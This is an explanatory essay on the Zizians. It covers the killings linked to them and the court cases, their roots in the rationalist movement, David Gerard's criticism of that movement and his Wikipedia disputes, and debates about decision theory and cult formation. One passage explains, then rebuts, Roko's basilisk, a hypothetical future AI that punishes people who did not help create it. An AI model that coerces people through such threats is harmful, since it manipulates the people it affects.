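# David Gerard on the Zizians and the rationalist movement

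## The Zizians and the killings linked to them

The Zizians are a small circle of people around the American blogger Ziz LaSota. US authorities link the circle to six violent deaths, three in late 2022 and three in January 2025. Outsiders coined the name, and the people it refers to do not use it and deny having a leader or being a group. The circle is an offshoot of the rationalist community, a loose movement concerned with better reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. That origin drew the attention of people who had been arguing about the rationalists for years, including David Gerard, a British-based writer and critic of the movement. As of early December 2026, no verdict had been reported in any of the prosecutions over the six deaths, so most claims about who did what remain allegations.

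### The rationalist community

The rationalist movement formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and LessWrong, the online forum he started in 2009. Yudkowsky argued in his essays that human thinking goes wrong in predictable ways, which people can learn to notice and correct. He also argued that an AI far more capable than any human would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, and would probably kill or disempower humanity unless its builders had got those goals right. Critics call this view "AI doom", usually dismissively.

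Rationalist institutions followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, did technical research on AI risk. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit, ran workshops on reasoning, and its events also brought people into the social scene. Many of the same people belonged to effective altruism, a movement that asks how to do the most good with one's money and career. Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction brought in more readers and introduced the phrase "heroic responsibility", the idea that someone who sees that a thing must happen stays responsible for it even if it is someone else's job. A reader who accepts all of this can come to see working on AI risk as the only career worth having.

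### LaSota and the break with CFAR

LaSota was one such reader, and as a student she read LessWrong and the Harry Potter serial avidly. She took a degree in computer engineering at the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, interned at NASA, and dropped out of a master's programme in Illinois. In 2016 she moved to the Bay Area, hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists there.

Because rents were high, LaSota and some friends tried living on boats. In 2017 she began recruiting for what she called the Rationalist Fleet. The group bought a Second World War-era tugboat, sailed it from Alaska to a harbour south of San Francisco, struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it.

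Her relations with CFAR worsened over roughly the same years. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of LaSota's beliefs and behaviour at earlier events. A committee overruled Salamon, but CFAR stopped inviting LaSota altogether after more staff raised concerns. LaSota and her friends accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women (LaSota is trans, as are many of the others), of misusing donors' money to buy a former staff member's silence, and of ignoring animals in their plans for a safe AI.

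In November 2019 LaSota, Emma Borhanian and two others, wearing robes and masks, took these accusations to CFAR's alumni reunion at a retreat in Occidental, California. Police responded heavily because an emergency call had led them to believe mistakenly that the protesters had guns, and because a group of children was on the site for a separate event. Officers arrested all four, then sent in a SWAT team to look for a fifth protester with a hatchet, who turned out to be a maintenance worker.

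The protest ended any prospect of a reconciliation. The four accused CFAR staff of making a false report so that armed police would be sent to confront them. They also filed a civil rights suit against Sonoma County, but a court dismissed it. An anonymous rationalist published a warning that called LaSota's friends a cult and named them "Zizians". One of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges in 2026. That person claims to have broken with the others in 2022, and no report links that person to the killings.

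### What the group believed

Most of what outsiders know about the group's ideas comes from blogs that its members wrote between about 2018 and 2022. Veganism is a constant theme. The members regarded eating meat as a grave crime against beings that can suffer, and they tied this to AI. In *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*, the San Francisco reporter Jay Barmann (2026) summarizes their argument that AI is going to take control of the Earth, so humans should set an example in how the strong treat innocent animals. LaSota thought that mainstream rationalists, who worried about what AI would do to people, were ignoring most of the world's minds.

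LaSota's second doctrine was that the two hemispheres of the brain can house two distinct persons, each with its own values and gender, and that either may be "good" or "evil". This led to a practice of trying to put one hemisphere to sleep while the other stayed awake. It was meant to free people from social conditioning so that they would act on their real values. Dolphins sleep this way, but there is no good evidence that people can, and in practice the exercise amounted to sleep deprivation. A member of the circle died by suicide in 2018. An anonymous rationalist blamed the technique, and LaSota later wrote that the member had not carried it out properly. Barmann reports that LaSota also believed trans women had intellectual and moral gifts that other people lacked.

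The remaining ideas came from the rationalists' own theory of choice. Yudkowsky published a forerunner of it in 2010 and later developed functional decision theory with his colleague Nate Soares. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if its decision fixed the output of every copy or prediction of its reasoning. Philosophers usually illustrate this with Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000 in an open box. It has also put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Under causal decision theory, the main rival, the player should take both boxes because their contents can no longer change. Under functional decision theory, the player should take only the closed box, because the predictor used a model of the player's reasoning that would have reached the same conclusion the player reaches now.

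If the prediction is right with probability p, taking one box pays p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both pays (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box pays more on average when p is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

The same reasoning applies when the predictor is a blackmailer. If he can foresee that his target will never pay, he gains nothing by making the threat. An agent who always refuses, even when paying would do less harm, will therefore face fewer threats. The Zizians took this to mean that they should resolutely oppose whatever they judged to be wrong, including social norms. That stretches the theory a long way, because the argument for refusing depends on an opponent who predicts the refusal and therefore holds back. If a landlord or a police officer doesn't do this, the person who refuses suffers the consequences.

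Roko's basilisk is the same blackmail problem with an AI making the threat. A LessWrong user named Roko posted it in 2010. A future AI that wants to have come into existence as early as possible might punish people who knew it was possible and did not help create it, because people who foresaw the punishment would have had a reason to help. Once the AI exists, the punishment can no longer change anything, so the threat works only if people today can predict the AI's policy and give in to it. Nobody can predict such a machine in that much detail, and by the theory's own logic, the AI has no reason to threaten someone who reliably ignores blackmail. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the forum for years, which helped make it famous. Most rationalists do not base their actions on the scenario, but the Zizians became fixated on it and on other apocalyptic scenarios.

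### The deaths

After the tugboat, some of the group moved into box trucks and trailers on a lot in Vallejo, California. Its owner, Curtis Lind, had kept a boat in the same harbour. By his account, they stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and he sued. On 15 November 2022, shortly before the eviction was due, Lind, then 80, went to see about a water leak. He said that several people struck him on the head, stabbed him about fifty times and ran a sword through him. He lost an eye. Lind had a pistol and shot two people, wounding one and killing Borhanian, who was 31. Prosecutors did not charge Lind, but charged two of the alleged attackers, Suri Dao and Somni Leatham, with murdering Borhanian. *'Zizian' suspect to face charges in escape attempt from Solano County jail*, a court report on the aggregator Briefly, gives the legal theory as felony murder, which can hold people responsible for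 a death that their crime set off, even when someone else fired the shot.

On 31 December 2022, someone shot and killed Richard Zajko, 72, and his wife Rita, 69, in their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle had got to know LaSota that year. Police found the bodies on 2 January and soon afterwards detained Michelle Zajko, LaSota and another associate, Daniel Blank, at a hotel near Philadelphia airport. Borhanian had reported LaSota drowned in a boating accident in August 2022. Police eventually released all three, LaSota only after she posted bail on charges of obstruction and disorderly conduct. She later stopped coming to court. Michelle Zajko now faces two counts of first-degree murder, which she denies.

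For most of the next two years, the group kept out of sight. Barmann reports that Zajko and Ophelia Bauckholt, a German mathematician who had been a well-paid trader in New York, helped support it. Zajko bought land in rural Vermont, and Bauckholt appears to have paid for two rentals in Chapel Hill, North Carolina.

**Vallejo, 17 January 2025.** An attacker stabbed Lind to death outside his property. Barmann notes that the county's district attorney had identified Lind in a statement a day earlier as the sole eyewitness to the 2022 stabbing. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, with the murder and allege that he meant to stop Lind from testifying.

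Three days later, on 20 January 2025, David Maland, a 44-year-old Border Patrol agent, pulled over a car on Interstate 91 in Coventry, Vermont. Teresa Youngblut, who had taken out a marriage licence with Snyder, was driving, and Bauckholt was with her. Federal agents had watched the pair on and off for about a week, since a hotel employee reported that they were wearing black tactical clothing and that one had a visible gun. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut drew a pistol and fired at least twice, that Bauckholt reached for a weapon, and that an agent then shot at both of them. Maland and Bauckholt died, and Youngblut was badly hurt. VTDigger (2025) reported that authorities have alleged that Michelle Zajko bought the guns.

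Youngblut's lawyers dispute parts of this. *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (Elder-Connors, 2026) describes a motion of 1 July 2026 in which they wrote that agents were trying to detain the two for "alien smuggling" although the agents knew that Bauckholt had a valid visa. Law enforcement had said that a database showed the visa as expired. A week later Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, reported a further filing in which the defence said there were "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts. If the defence is right about the stop, the agents become weaker witnesses, but that would not settle who shot Maland.

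Most news organisations count six deaths, which includes everyone who died in these four episodes. The figure can mislead because two of the six belonged to the group: Lind shot Borhanian in what prosecutors treat as self-defence, and Bauckholt died in the exchange with the Border Patrol. The other four were alleged murder victims from outside the group. Ngo Comment, a polemical newsletter, put the total at "at least eight" in June 2025. The most likely explanation is that such higher counts include suicides among people around LaSota, such as the one in 2018, but this is an inference.

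### The cases in December 2026

In the Vermont case, Youngblut at first faced only assault and firearms charges. In August 2025 a grand jury returned a four-count indictment, which the Justice Department announced in *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont*. The indictment covers Maland's murder, armed assault on two other agents and related firearms offences, but has no count for Bauckholt's death. The Associated Press (2025) reported that week that the government would seek the death penalty. Youngblut pleaded not guilty in September 2025, according to WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025). The case then stalled for a year. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that at a hearing on 28 September 2026, Judge Christina Reiss said she would no longer leave the exchange of evidence "unsupervised"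 and called the parties back for 23 November.

In Pennsylvania, District Attorney Tanner Rouse charged Michelle Zajko with the two murders and conspiracy on 24 June 2026. His public statements don't identify the shooter. Keays (2026) reports in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* that Rouse told reporters he was certain Zajko "was in the home and arranged for the death of her parents", but also that she had not acted alone and that he did not know who had helped her. Barmann adds that the prosecution has no "smoking gun". Its evidence includes a neighbour's doorbell recording from around the time of the killings, in which someone shouts "Mom!". A year before she was charged, Zajko wrote to the press, "I didn't murder my parents."

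The California case over Borhanian's death should reach trial in January 2027, after long delays over one defendant's fitness to stand trial. Lind cannot testify because he was murdered, and Snyder is being prosecuted separately for that killing. Another resident of the lot has described the aftermath under oath, but he is old and ill and could not remember parts of it. In October 2026 a judge added an attempted-escape charge against Leatham.

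No prosecutor has publicly charged LaSota with any of the killings, and her cases concern guns and missed court dates. In February 2025 a landowner in Frostburg, Maryland, called the police about three people who had parked box trucks on his property and asked to camp there. Officers arrested LaSota, Zajko and Blank. State indictments a month later brought nine charges against LaSota, fourteen against Zajko and twelve against Blank, according to KOB's *New gun charges filed against the leader and 2 followers*. All were misdemeanours, but prosecutors added felony drug charges that June.

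A federal grand jury indicted LaSota on 18 June 2025 for possessing firearms and ammunition as a fugitive from justice. The weapons included a .50-calibre rifle, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, in *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition as a Fugitive*. Open Vallejo (2025) reported that she had outstanding warrants in Sonoma County and Pennsylvania and faced up to 15 years in prison if convicted. She pleaded not guilty in November 2025. In March 2026 her lawyer requested a competency evaluation, saying that she could not follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. The judge granted the request. Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that LaSota would represent herself. American courts let only competent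 defendants give up counsel, so she was presumably found competent.

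## David Gerard and his commentary on the group

David Gerard had been criticising the rationalist movement for more than a decade by the time of the killings in January 2025. He is an Australian systems administrator who moved to Britain, and most of his writing is online, on wikis and forums and in his own newsletters. The fullest account of his career is *Reliable Sources* (2024), an opponent's very long essay about his work on Wikipedia. The opponent, Jack Despain Zhou, writes as TracingWoodgrains, and Quillette's *Unreliable Sources* (2024) introduced him as an independent writer and law student. *Reliable Sources* quotes Gerard's posts and edits at length, so its outline of his career is probably sound, but its account of his motives needs more caution.

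### From wikis to Pivot to AI

In the 1990s Gerard campaigned online against the Church of Scientology, which he saw as a threat to free speech on the internet. He became a Wikipedia administrator in 2004 and later served as the site's volunteer press contact in Britain. Administrators can lock pages and block editors, but they have no special authority over article content. By 2024 he had edited Wikipedia more than 200,000 times. He also ran the servers for RationalWiki, a separate site that rebuts and mocks pseudoscience, and had made over 30,000 edits there.

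Gerard wrote his first attack on Bitcoin in 2011 and later published two books on cryptocurrency, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* and *Libra Shrugged*. TracingWoodgrains points out that a bitcoin cost about $6 when Gerard started and about $50,000 in 2024. Gerard missed an investment, but the price increase doesn't show he was wrong about the industry, which TracingWoodgrains agrees has been full of crooks.

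More recently Gerard has turned to AI. The podcaster Stilgherrian, in *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard* (February 2026), introduced him as the producer of Pivot to AI, a newsletter about what Gerard considers an AI bubble. One of its headlines from September 2025 reads "OpenAI fights the evil scheming AI! — which doesn't exist yet". Gerard thinks the industry exaggerates what AI can do, while the rationalists fear that it will become too powerful to control, so he disagrees with them about the technology as well as about their community.

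Gerard joined LessWrong in October 2010 at a friend's urging. He wrote more than three thousand comments there and often praised how clever the other users were. In his early RationalWiki article on the site, he called most of its posts very interesting but complained of "the personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky". By early 2014 he was calling much of the forum repellent, and he soon stopped taking part regularly. That was before LaSota moved to the Bay Area, so his first-hand knowledge of the forum probably doesn't cover her circle.

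Two subjects came to dominate his criticism. The first was Roko's basilisk, the AI blackmail scenario. Gerard called it "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong" and predicted that every history of the site would include it. He then worked to make that happen, editing RationalWiki's article on the basilisk hundreds of times and, from July 2014, maintaining the passage about it in Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. On his forum profile, Gerard jokingly takes credit for bringing Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together, apparently because the two met over a pun on the basilisk.

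The other subject was neoreaction, a far-right movement that grew out of the programmer Curtis Yarvin's blog and wants to replace democracy with something like monarchy. Gerard argued that LessWrong had a significant connection to it. His claim had some basis. Michael Anissimov, who had worked for Yudkowsky's institute, publicly identified as a neoreactionary after he left in 2012, and TechCrunch mentioned in passing that neoreactionaries occasionally turned up on the forum. But fewer than 2% of respondents to a survey of LessWrong users identified with the movement. Yudkowsky denounced it, and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander wrote a long rebuttal of its claims.

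TracingWoodgrains concludes that Gerard largely manufactured the association. A commenter on the essay thought this understated the link, and mentioned a party that Yarvin held around Manifest, a conference that many rationalists attend. The party is evidence of social contact, but not of shared politics. Gerard also made his case against Alexander in a friendlier setting, as a guest on I Don't Speak German, a podcast about the far right, in the episode *Scott Alexander Slate Star Codex with David Gerard and Elizabeth Sandifer*.

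### What he said about the Zizians in 2025

Around 10 or 11 September 2025, Gerard posted a link to New Humanist's *Several killings have been linked to a movement that calls itself “rationalist”* on SneerClub, a forum for mocking rationalists. A copy of the thread, *The rationalist murders*, shows that he added only a joke alibi for Luigi Mangione, saying that Mangione had been at Bible study with him. Mangione has pleaded not guilty to murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and the article connects him to online rationalism. This account of Gerard's commentary is based only on that post and does not cover Pivot to AI, where he may have argued the case more fully.

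People who connect the killings to rationalism may mean that LaSota's circle came out of the rationalist subculture, that its ideas caused the violence, or that the subculture is to blame for it. Gerard's post makes none of these claims. The New Humanist article he shared does hold the community partly responsible, but people share articles for many reasons, and his only comment makes fun of something in it. At most, the post suggests that he thought the connection was worth the forum's attention.

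SneerClub is also an unlikely place for careful argument. Its description, shown above a comment by the user pja (2025), includes the line "This is sneer club, not debate club." Other users went further than Gerard. Early in 2025 TinyTimmyTokyo reposted a long comment by a former insider who thought the rationalist scene offered ideal conditions for cults. Under Gerard's link, an unnamed user complained that the article played down how long the movement had been unhinged. Gerard's membership in the forum does not show that he shares these opinions. He was still active there in April 2026, when a list of recent posts by dgerard and CinnasVerses had his at the top.

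### The fight over his Wikipedia editing

TracingWoodgrains published his essay before the January 2025 killings, so it doesn't cover Gerard's response to them. TracingWoodgrains accuses Gerard of using Wikipedia to pursue personal grudges, above all against rationalists. The method depended on a Wikipedia rule that editors must support what they write with sources that other editors accept as reliable, so anyone who influences the list of reliable sources influences many articles.

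According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard applied the rule unevenly. On RationalWiki he wrote of the Huffington Post that "The truth is not in them", but on Wikipedia he defended it as a perfectly normal news organisation. He wanted Wikipedia to stop citing Quillette, a magazine more sympathetic to the rationalists. A mocking site and an encyclopedia have different standards, and an editor may reasonably trust one outlet more than another, so these examples are at best weak evidence for the charge.

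The essay is stronger where it traces a single citation to its origin. Gerard had collected material on the basilisk and neoreaction for RationalWiki. In 2016 he said he had spent six months helping his friend Elizabeth Sandifer research, edit and publicise *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book on the same subjects that cites RationalWiki's basilisk article. Adam Riggio, whom TracingWoodgrains describes as a friend of a friend of Gerard's, then wrote an essay about the book. Gerard cited Riggio's essay on Wikipedia to support the passage that tied LessWrong to neoreaction. A reader who checked the footnote would have found an apparently independent writer, and would not have learned that the Wikipedia editor had helped produce the book.

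Gerard also cited Breitbart and the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which had both made the same connection. TracingWoodgrains suspects they got it from Gerard's own articles but could not confirm this, and the German paper told him its notes no longer existed.

Gerard eventually lost some of his Wikipedia editing rights over a dispute about Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex under that pen name. In June 2020 Alexander announced that the New York Times planned to print his real name, and said this would endanger him and disrupt his work with patients. Gerard started editing Alexander's Wikipedia article the next day. He repeatedly restored a reference to an academic paper Alexander had published under his real name. He was also sending material to the Times reporter, Cade Metz. When the Times article appeared in February 2021, Gerard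 wrote that he had sent Metz "SO MUCH material" and could see "the ghosts" of it in the text.

Wikipedia editors are not supposed to edit the biography of anyone with whom they are in a significant dispute. Other editors raised this rule and, after a long argument, voted to ban Gerard from editing on the subject of Scott Alexander. The ban is better evidence than anything TracingWoodgrains infers about Gerard's feelings, because the editors imposed it under Wikipedia's own rules and after hearing from Gerard's allies.

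Gerard had clashed earlier with Wikipedia's arbitration committee, its highest body for settling disputes. In 2009 the committee removed his access to other editors' IP addresses over a blog post about an Australian political blogger. Gerard called the committee's statement libellous, and the committee withdrew it after the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyer intervened. In 2013 the committee admonished him for locking the article on Chelsea Manning, the convicted military leaker, after another editor had changed its title to her new name. He believed he was protecting a trans woman from disrespect, and many people would now side with him.

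During the 2021 debate, Gerard denied having a conflict of interest and told his critics to stop "casting aspersions" and show evidence from his edits. One defender argued that a conflict of interest would have to be two-sided, and another that sanctions exist to prevent harm, not to punish. In an earlier argument over effective altruism, Gerard had said that opposing a fringe movement is not equivalent to promoting one. He had a point, since rejecting astrology doesn't make an astronomer unfit to edit an article about it. But the rule in the Alexander case was about personal disputes, which can distort an editor's judgement even when the editor is right about the subject. When TracingWoodgrains asked him to comment on the essay, Gerard declined, writing that he couldn't see it as a "productive use of my time".

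TracingWoodgrains says he can't pretend to be neutral. He counts many rationalists as friends and admits he had wondered when Gerard would turn on him. His essay presents Gerard as a spurned lover taking revenge on LessWrong and on the internet that had disappointed him. Several LessWrong users who were not fond of Gerard valued the record of his edits but objected that the psychological story went well beyond the evidence. TracingWoodgrains replied that he had marked his opinions as opinions and that people would not have read a bare list of edits.

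### The complaint about the New York Times

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who is friendly with the rationalists but does not consider himself one of them, was angry about the same New York Times article. In *Archive for February, 2021*, Aaronson (2021) asked on 15 February how "an angry SneerClubber" had ended up "basically dictating" its content, "according to his own boast". This overstates what Gerard is known to have said. He did boast about his influence, but he also complained that the paper had put his material through a "mealymouthed centrist filter" and that it "isn't the article we wanted". Aaronson had himself spent many hours briefing Metz and had urged other people to talk to him, so Metz evidently heard from both sides.

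Two days earlier, Aaronson had listed fourteen objections to the article. He objected to insinuation and missing context, and said that false statements were not the problem. For example, the article dwelt on rationalism as a route into the far right but did not mention that Alexander had talked some of his readers out of voting for Trump. If Gerard's influence did harm here, it did so by affecting which facts the Times chose to print.

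LessWrong users tend to think Gerard's influence is very large. In a discussion after the Zizians made the news, one user called Gerard and RationalWiki by far the biggest source of hostility to the community. The user estimated that about two-thirds of the negative statements made about rationalists a decade earlier originated with them, and considered the press coverage of the Zizians minor by comparison. Someone else asked whether it mattered if the negative statements were true. In a different discussion, a user remembered a friend who thought everyone on LessWrong was an idiot because of the basilisk, and who seemed to have read only the Wikipedia article. A community under attack may find it comforting to trace the criticism to one man, and nobody appears to have measured how much of it came from him.

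### What his motives do and don't affect

It matters whether Gerard's account is accurate, but his motives can't settle that. A person with a grudge has reason to look for damaging facts as well as to invent them. LaSota's ties to LessWrong and CFAR are real whatever Gerard's intentions.

TracingWoodgrains wrote in 2024 that the basilisk "meant more to David Gerard than it ever did to any rationalist". But LaSota and her friends, then little known outside the movement, had come up through it and become fixated on the idea years before. Gerard was therefore right that some people took the basilisk very seriously. They were only a handful, though, and had fallen out with the main institutions, so their fixation does not support the impression a reader might have taken from the Wikipedia article that the basilisk was central to LessWrong.

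Gerard's motives matter where readers have to rely on his selection of facts. The Wikipedia article once included a survey showing how few LessWrong users were neoreactionaries. Gerard had added it himself, but he later questioned its reliability and then removed it while giving neoreaction its own section. Readers of his commentary on the Zizians should check for similar omissions, such as whether he mentions CFAR's efforts to keep LaSota away. They should read his opponents just as carefully, since rationalists have an obvious interest in treating the Zizians as outsiders.

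Readers may also mistake one source for three if Gerard gives a claim to a journalist and an encyclopedia then cites the journalist. This matters for broad statements about what rationalists believe or whom they associate with, but much less for the killings, where the evidence comes from police, prosecutors, defence filings and witnesses rather than from Gerard.

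## Does the violence reflect on rationalism and AI doom?

Someone can accept that the Zizians met through the rationalist movement without accepting that the movement's ideas led them to violence, that its social life produces groups like theirs, or that it shares the blame.

### Where the members met

Almost nobody disputes the shared origin. The San Francisco news site SFist accepts it, and so does the journalist Max Read, who wrote about the group in his newsletter, Read Max, soon after the Vermont shooting.

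The usual defence is that rationalists shut LaSota out and put up a website to warn others about her. Salamon, the CFAR co-founder, later said she had been physically afraid of LaSota at the 2018 summer programme. But rationalists excluded LaSota late, after she had attended three CFAR events between 2014 and 2018.

Shutting people out may also make them worse. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist and animal welfare researcher, makes this argument in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 essay about several groups, including the Zizians. When a group falls out of favour, its members have to defend it at every party, so they go to fewer parties and lose touch with people who might have talked sense into them. Brennan advises friends to stay in contact and not to attack the group. Some LessWrong users instead advised people to keep away from the Zizians and look after their own safety.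 Brennan's advice is easier to follow early on, before anyone is frightened.

Better screening at workshops would not have caught everyone. According to Brennan, Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of murdering Curtis Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. A LessWrong user who attended a CFAR workshop recalled that staff interviewed him beforehand. He asked what they could have looked for to identify a future leader of a violent group.

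### Decision theory and unlimited stakes

Academics who study abusive groups often treat the beliefs as secondary and attribute the control to threats, lost sleep, isolation and a manipulative leader. But most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs caused the harm in their groups. Brennan thinks this is also true of the Zizians, and blames their violence on an obscure version of decision theory in which "you should always escalate when threatened". The Zizians had argued for it seriously for years before anyone was hurt, and apparently nobody was around to coerce Snyder.

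Brennan is more confident about this than the evidence allows. Brennan says that the Zizians have no former members and cut themselves off from old friends, so anything the essay says about them is "inherently speculative", but then calls the evidence about their motive "unequivocal". One of the four people arrested at the 2019 protest does now claim to have left the group. The rule about escalation is also hard to trace to LaSota. Apollo Mojave's warning website, *The Zizians*, lists functional decision theory first among the group's ideas. Read found a never-surrender rule on that site and thought it sounded like LaSota, but could not find it in her own writing.

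Defenders of the decision theory reply that the group misunderstood it. In the comments on *Some thoughts on the cults LW had*, a LessWrong post that predates the 2025 killings, one user compared blaming decision theory to blaming "Consequentialism", the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results. The user denied that the group had "any actual and correct grasp" of the theory, and the post's author agreed that the group had misused it. Yudkowsky has described the group's mistake as acting as if everyone could predict them perfectly.

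Simple algebra shows how much depends on that mistake. Suppose giving in to a threat does you harm Y and fighting does you a greater harm, F. Someone who always gives in is threatened with probability q, and someone known to fight with a lower probability, r. Fighting is the better policy only if r × F is less than q × Y. If fighting is a hundred times as harmful as giving in, a reputation for fighting has to prevent more than 99 of every 100 threats. Against a landlord who will go to court regardless, r is about equal to q, so fighting is far worse. One LessWrong user remarked that people who live this way end up walking into bullets that were not meant for them.

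In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory for a journal, which rejected it. He thinks the theory gives absurd advice about blackmail even when people read it correctly. Once a blackmailer has made his threat, refusing can no longer prevent it, yet the theory still requires the victim to refuse and be ruined. Its supporters answer that known refusers rarely face threats. This dispute is about refusing to pay. Justifying a stabbing takes further premises about whom it is acceptable to hurt, and decision theory does not supply them.

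Those premises may have come from how high the group believed the stakes were. The Nation (2025) calls fear of AI the one constant in the group's ideology and quotes a critic who said that anything can seem reasonable if "the stakes are literally all of sentient life". By this reasoning, an act that does harm C and has probability p of producing a benefit V looks worthwhile whenever p × V is greater than C. Someone who believes that one death might save ten billion lives would therefore find it worthwhile at any chance of success above one in ten billion.

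Brennan recommends believing an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is permissible or that nothing else matters. If an argument has 30 independent steps, each 96% likely to be correct, the chance that all 30 are correct is about 29% (0.96^30). Someone who checks the steps one at a time will find nothing wrong, because each is very likely to be correct.

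The 29% figure depends on the steps being independent. If they are either all true or all false, the whole argument could be 96% likely. A failed argument can also have a true conclusion, for reasons it doesn't include.

The calculation also wouldn't stop a person who thinks the stakes are unlimited, since 29% of an enormous benefit is still enormous. Such a person has left out the chance that violence will make things worse. If a killing is as likely to set the cause back as to advance it, the expected benefit is zero however large the stakes. For the animal cause, a setback looks much more likely. A LessWrong user who took animal suffering seriously pointed out that persuading one person to become vegan spares at least as many animals as killing a meat-eater, and is legal. Brennan also suggests that rationalists revive the idea of "ethical injunctions", things such as murder that a person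 should not do even with a really good argument for doing them.

Ideology may also have mattered less than all this suggests. The two attacks on Lind have familiar possible motives, an eviction and his expected testimony. Michelle Zajko denies killing her parents, so she has not given a motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a 20-page handwritten letter in which she presented herself and her friends as victims of a conspiracy. None of the four people from outside the group who died had any known connection with AI. The Nation writes that only the Zizians have allegedly murdered anyone "because of" their fears about AI, but the causal link is the weak part of that claim.

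Christopher Beam investigated the group for the New York Times in July 2025 and wrote that the killings seemed to be driven less by ideology than by revenge and mental health problems. A LessWrong user agreed, but was surprised to read it in that newspaper. The blurb for Beam's podcast interview, California Sun's *Christopher Beam on how AI safety birthed a killing spree* (2025), leaves out his conclusion and describes the group as turning fears about AI into "deadly extremism".

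The group also drew on ideas from outside rationalism. One LessWrong user described their outlook as a mixture of rationalism, radical anarchism and veganism, and LaSota's own inventions about the brain. Another compared them to the Bonnot Gang, French anarchists who robbed banks before the First World War, and to the Red Army Faction in West Germany. Both of those groups turned to violence without any decision theory. A third user objected that very few vegans or anarchists kill anyone, and that the Zizians' actions were so reckless and useless to their cause that their stranger beliefs must have played some part. That seems right, though mental illness could also explain the recklessness.

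### Why the community produces high-demand groups

A high-demand group asks for unusual commitment and isolates its members. The term is more neutral than "cult". The rationalist community has produced several such groups, and Read and Brennan both tried to work out why.

Read thinks rationalism attracts and trains people who are easy to recruit. He quotes LessWrong's description of who will like the site, which includes people who change their minds for a good argument and are not afraid of weird conclusions. He considers these qualities good individually, but argues that together they describe someone who feels inadequate, wants friends and is "endlessly persuadable by sophistry". Such a person has given up the ability to say "that sounds nuts" and walk away without a rebuttal. Read compares the movement to Scientology and other Californian self-improvement schemes, but writes that rationalism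 does not in itself necessarily lead people into violence.

Gerard wrote quickly, mainly from blogs and forum posts, and got Lind's first name wrong. His argument also does not easily explain why thousands of people who fit the description never joined a harmful group. Brennan adds that the same openness helped rationalists take the Covid pandemic seriously while others were still saying masks did not work.

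Brennan had much better access. The essay draws on conversations with ten people once associated with various groups around the movement, including the Zizians, and with others who remembered its early years. Brennan admits to being unusually close to the subject, since the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. That closeness probably made people franker. But ten people whom one insider could reach are not a representative sample. They were also looking back on painful events, and most of what they described happened in groups other than the Zizians.

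Much of the evidence comes from two of those groups, Leverage Research and Black Lotus. Leverage was an independent organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its staff held hours-long "debugging" sessions on one another's minds, and some came to believe that "demons" could pass between people. It split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill, whom two former partners accused of abuse in 2018. According to a Bloomberg report that Read quotes, a CFAR committee had largely cleared him of earlier claims and praised his "heroic responsibility", the virtue from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. After an outcry, CFAR apologised and banned him from its events.

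In Brennan's account, the trouble starts because Yudkowsky's early essays seem to promise that people can learn to think better, fix their lives and help save the world. This appeals most to people with serious problems, such as mental illness, unemployment or a lack of affordable housing. Many are trans people whose families have cut them off. When they arrive, they find an ordinary social scene. Many also believe AI may soon kill everyone, and most lack the skills to work on the problem. Some then join any project that offers them a role in that work, and the unlucky ones end up in a group that harms them.

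Vulnerability does not explain everything, because some vulnerable people did well. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and out of work when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He too believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. The people around him helped him learn programming, and he now has a normal job and gives money to charity. When Brennan asked interviewees what they had done all day, people from groups that turned out well talked about learning to drive or getting a first programming job. Those from damaging groups remembered hours-long conversations about psychology, including tense ones about what it meant that someone had eaten the last chip.

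Brennan concludes that groups stay healthier when they have a task in the outside world at which they can visibly fail. This is plausible and fits Leverage, where a team working on a cryptocurrency was more functional than the teams that spent their time on psychological debugging. But the cause could also run the other way, if people start analysing each other once a project is already going badly. The Zizians are also an awkward example, because sailing a tugboat down from Alaska is a very practical project. They had abandoned the boat before the violence began, though, so the rule may still hold. An interviewee described a similar pattern, of friends shut up in a house with the curtains drawn. The interviewee did not think the Zizians fitted it, but Brennan wrote in a footnote, "I kind of do."

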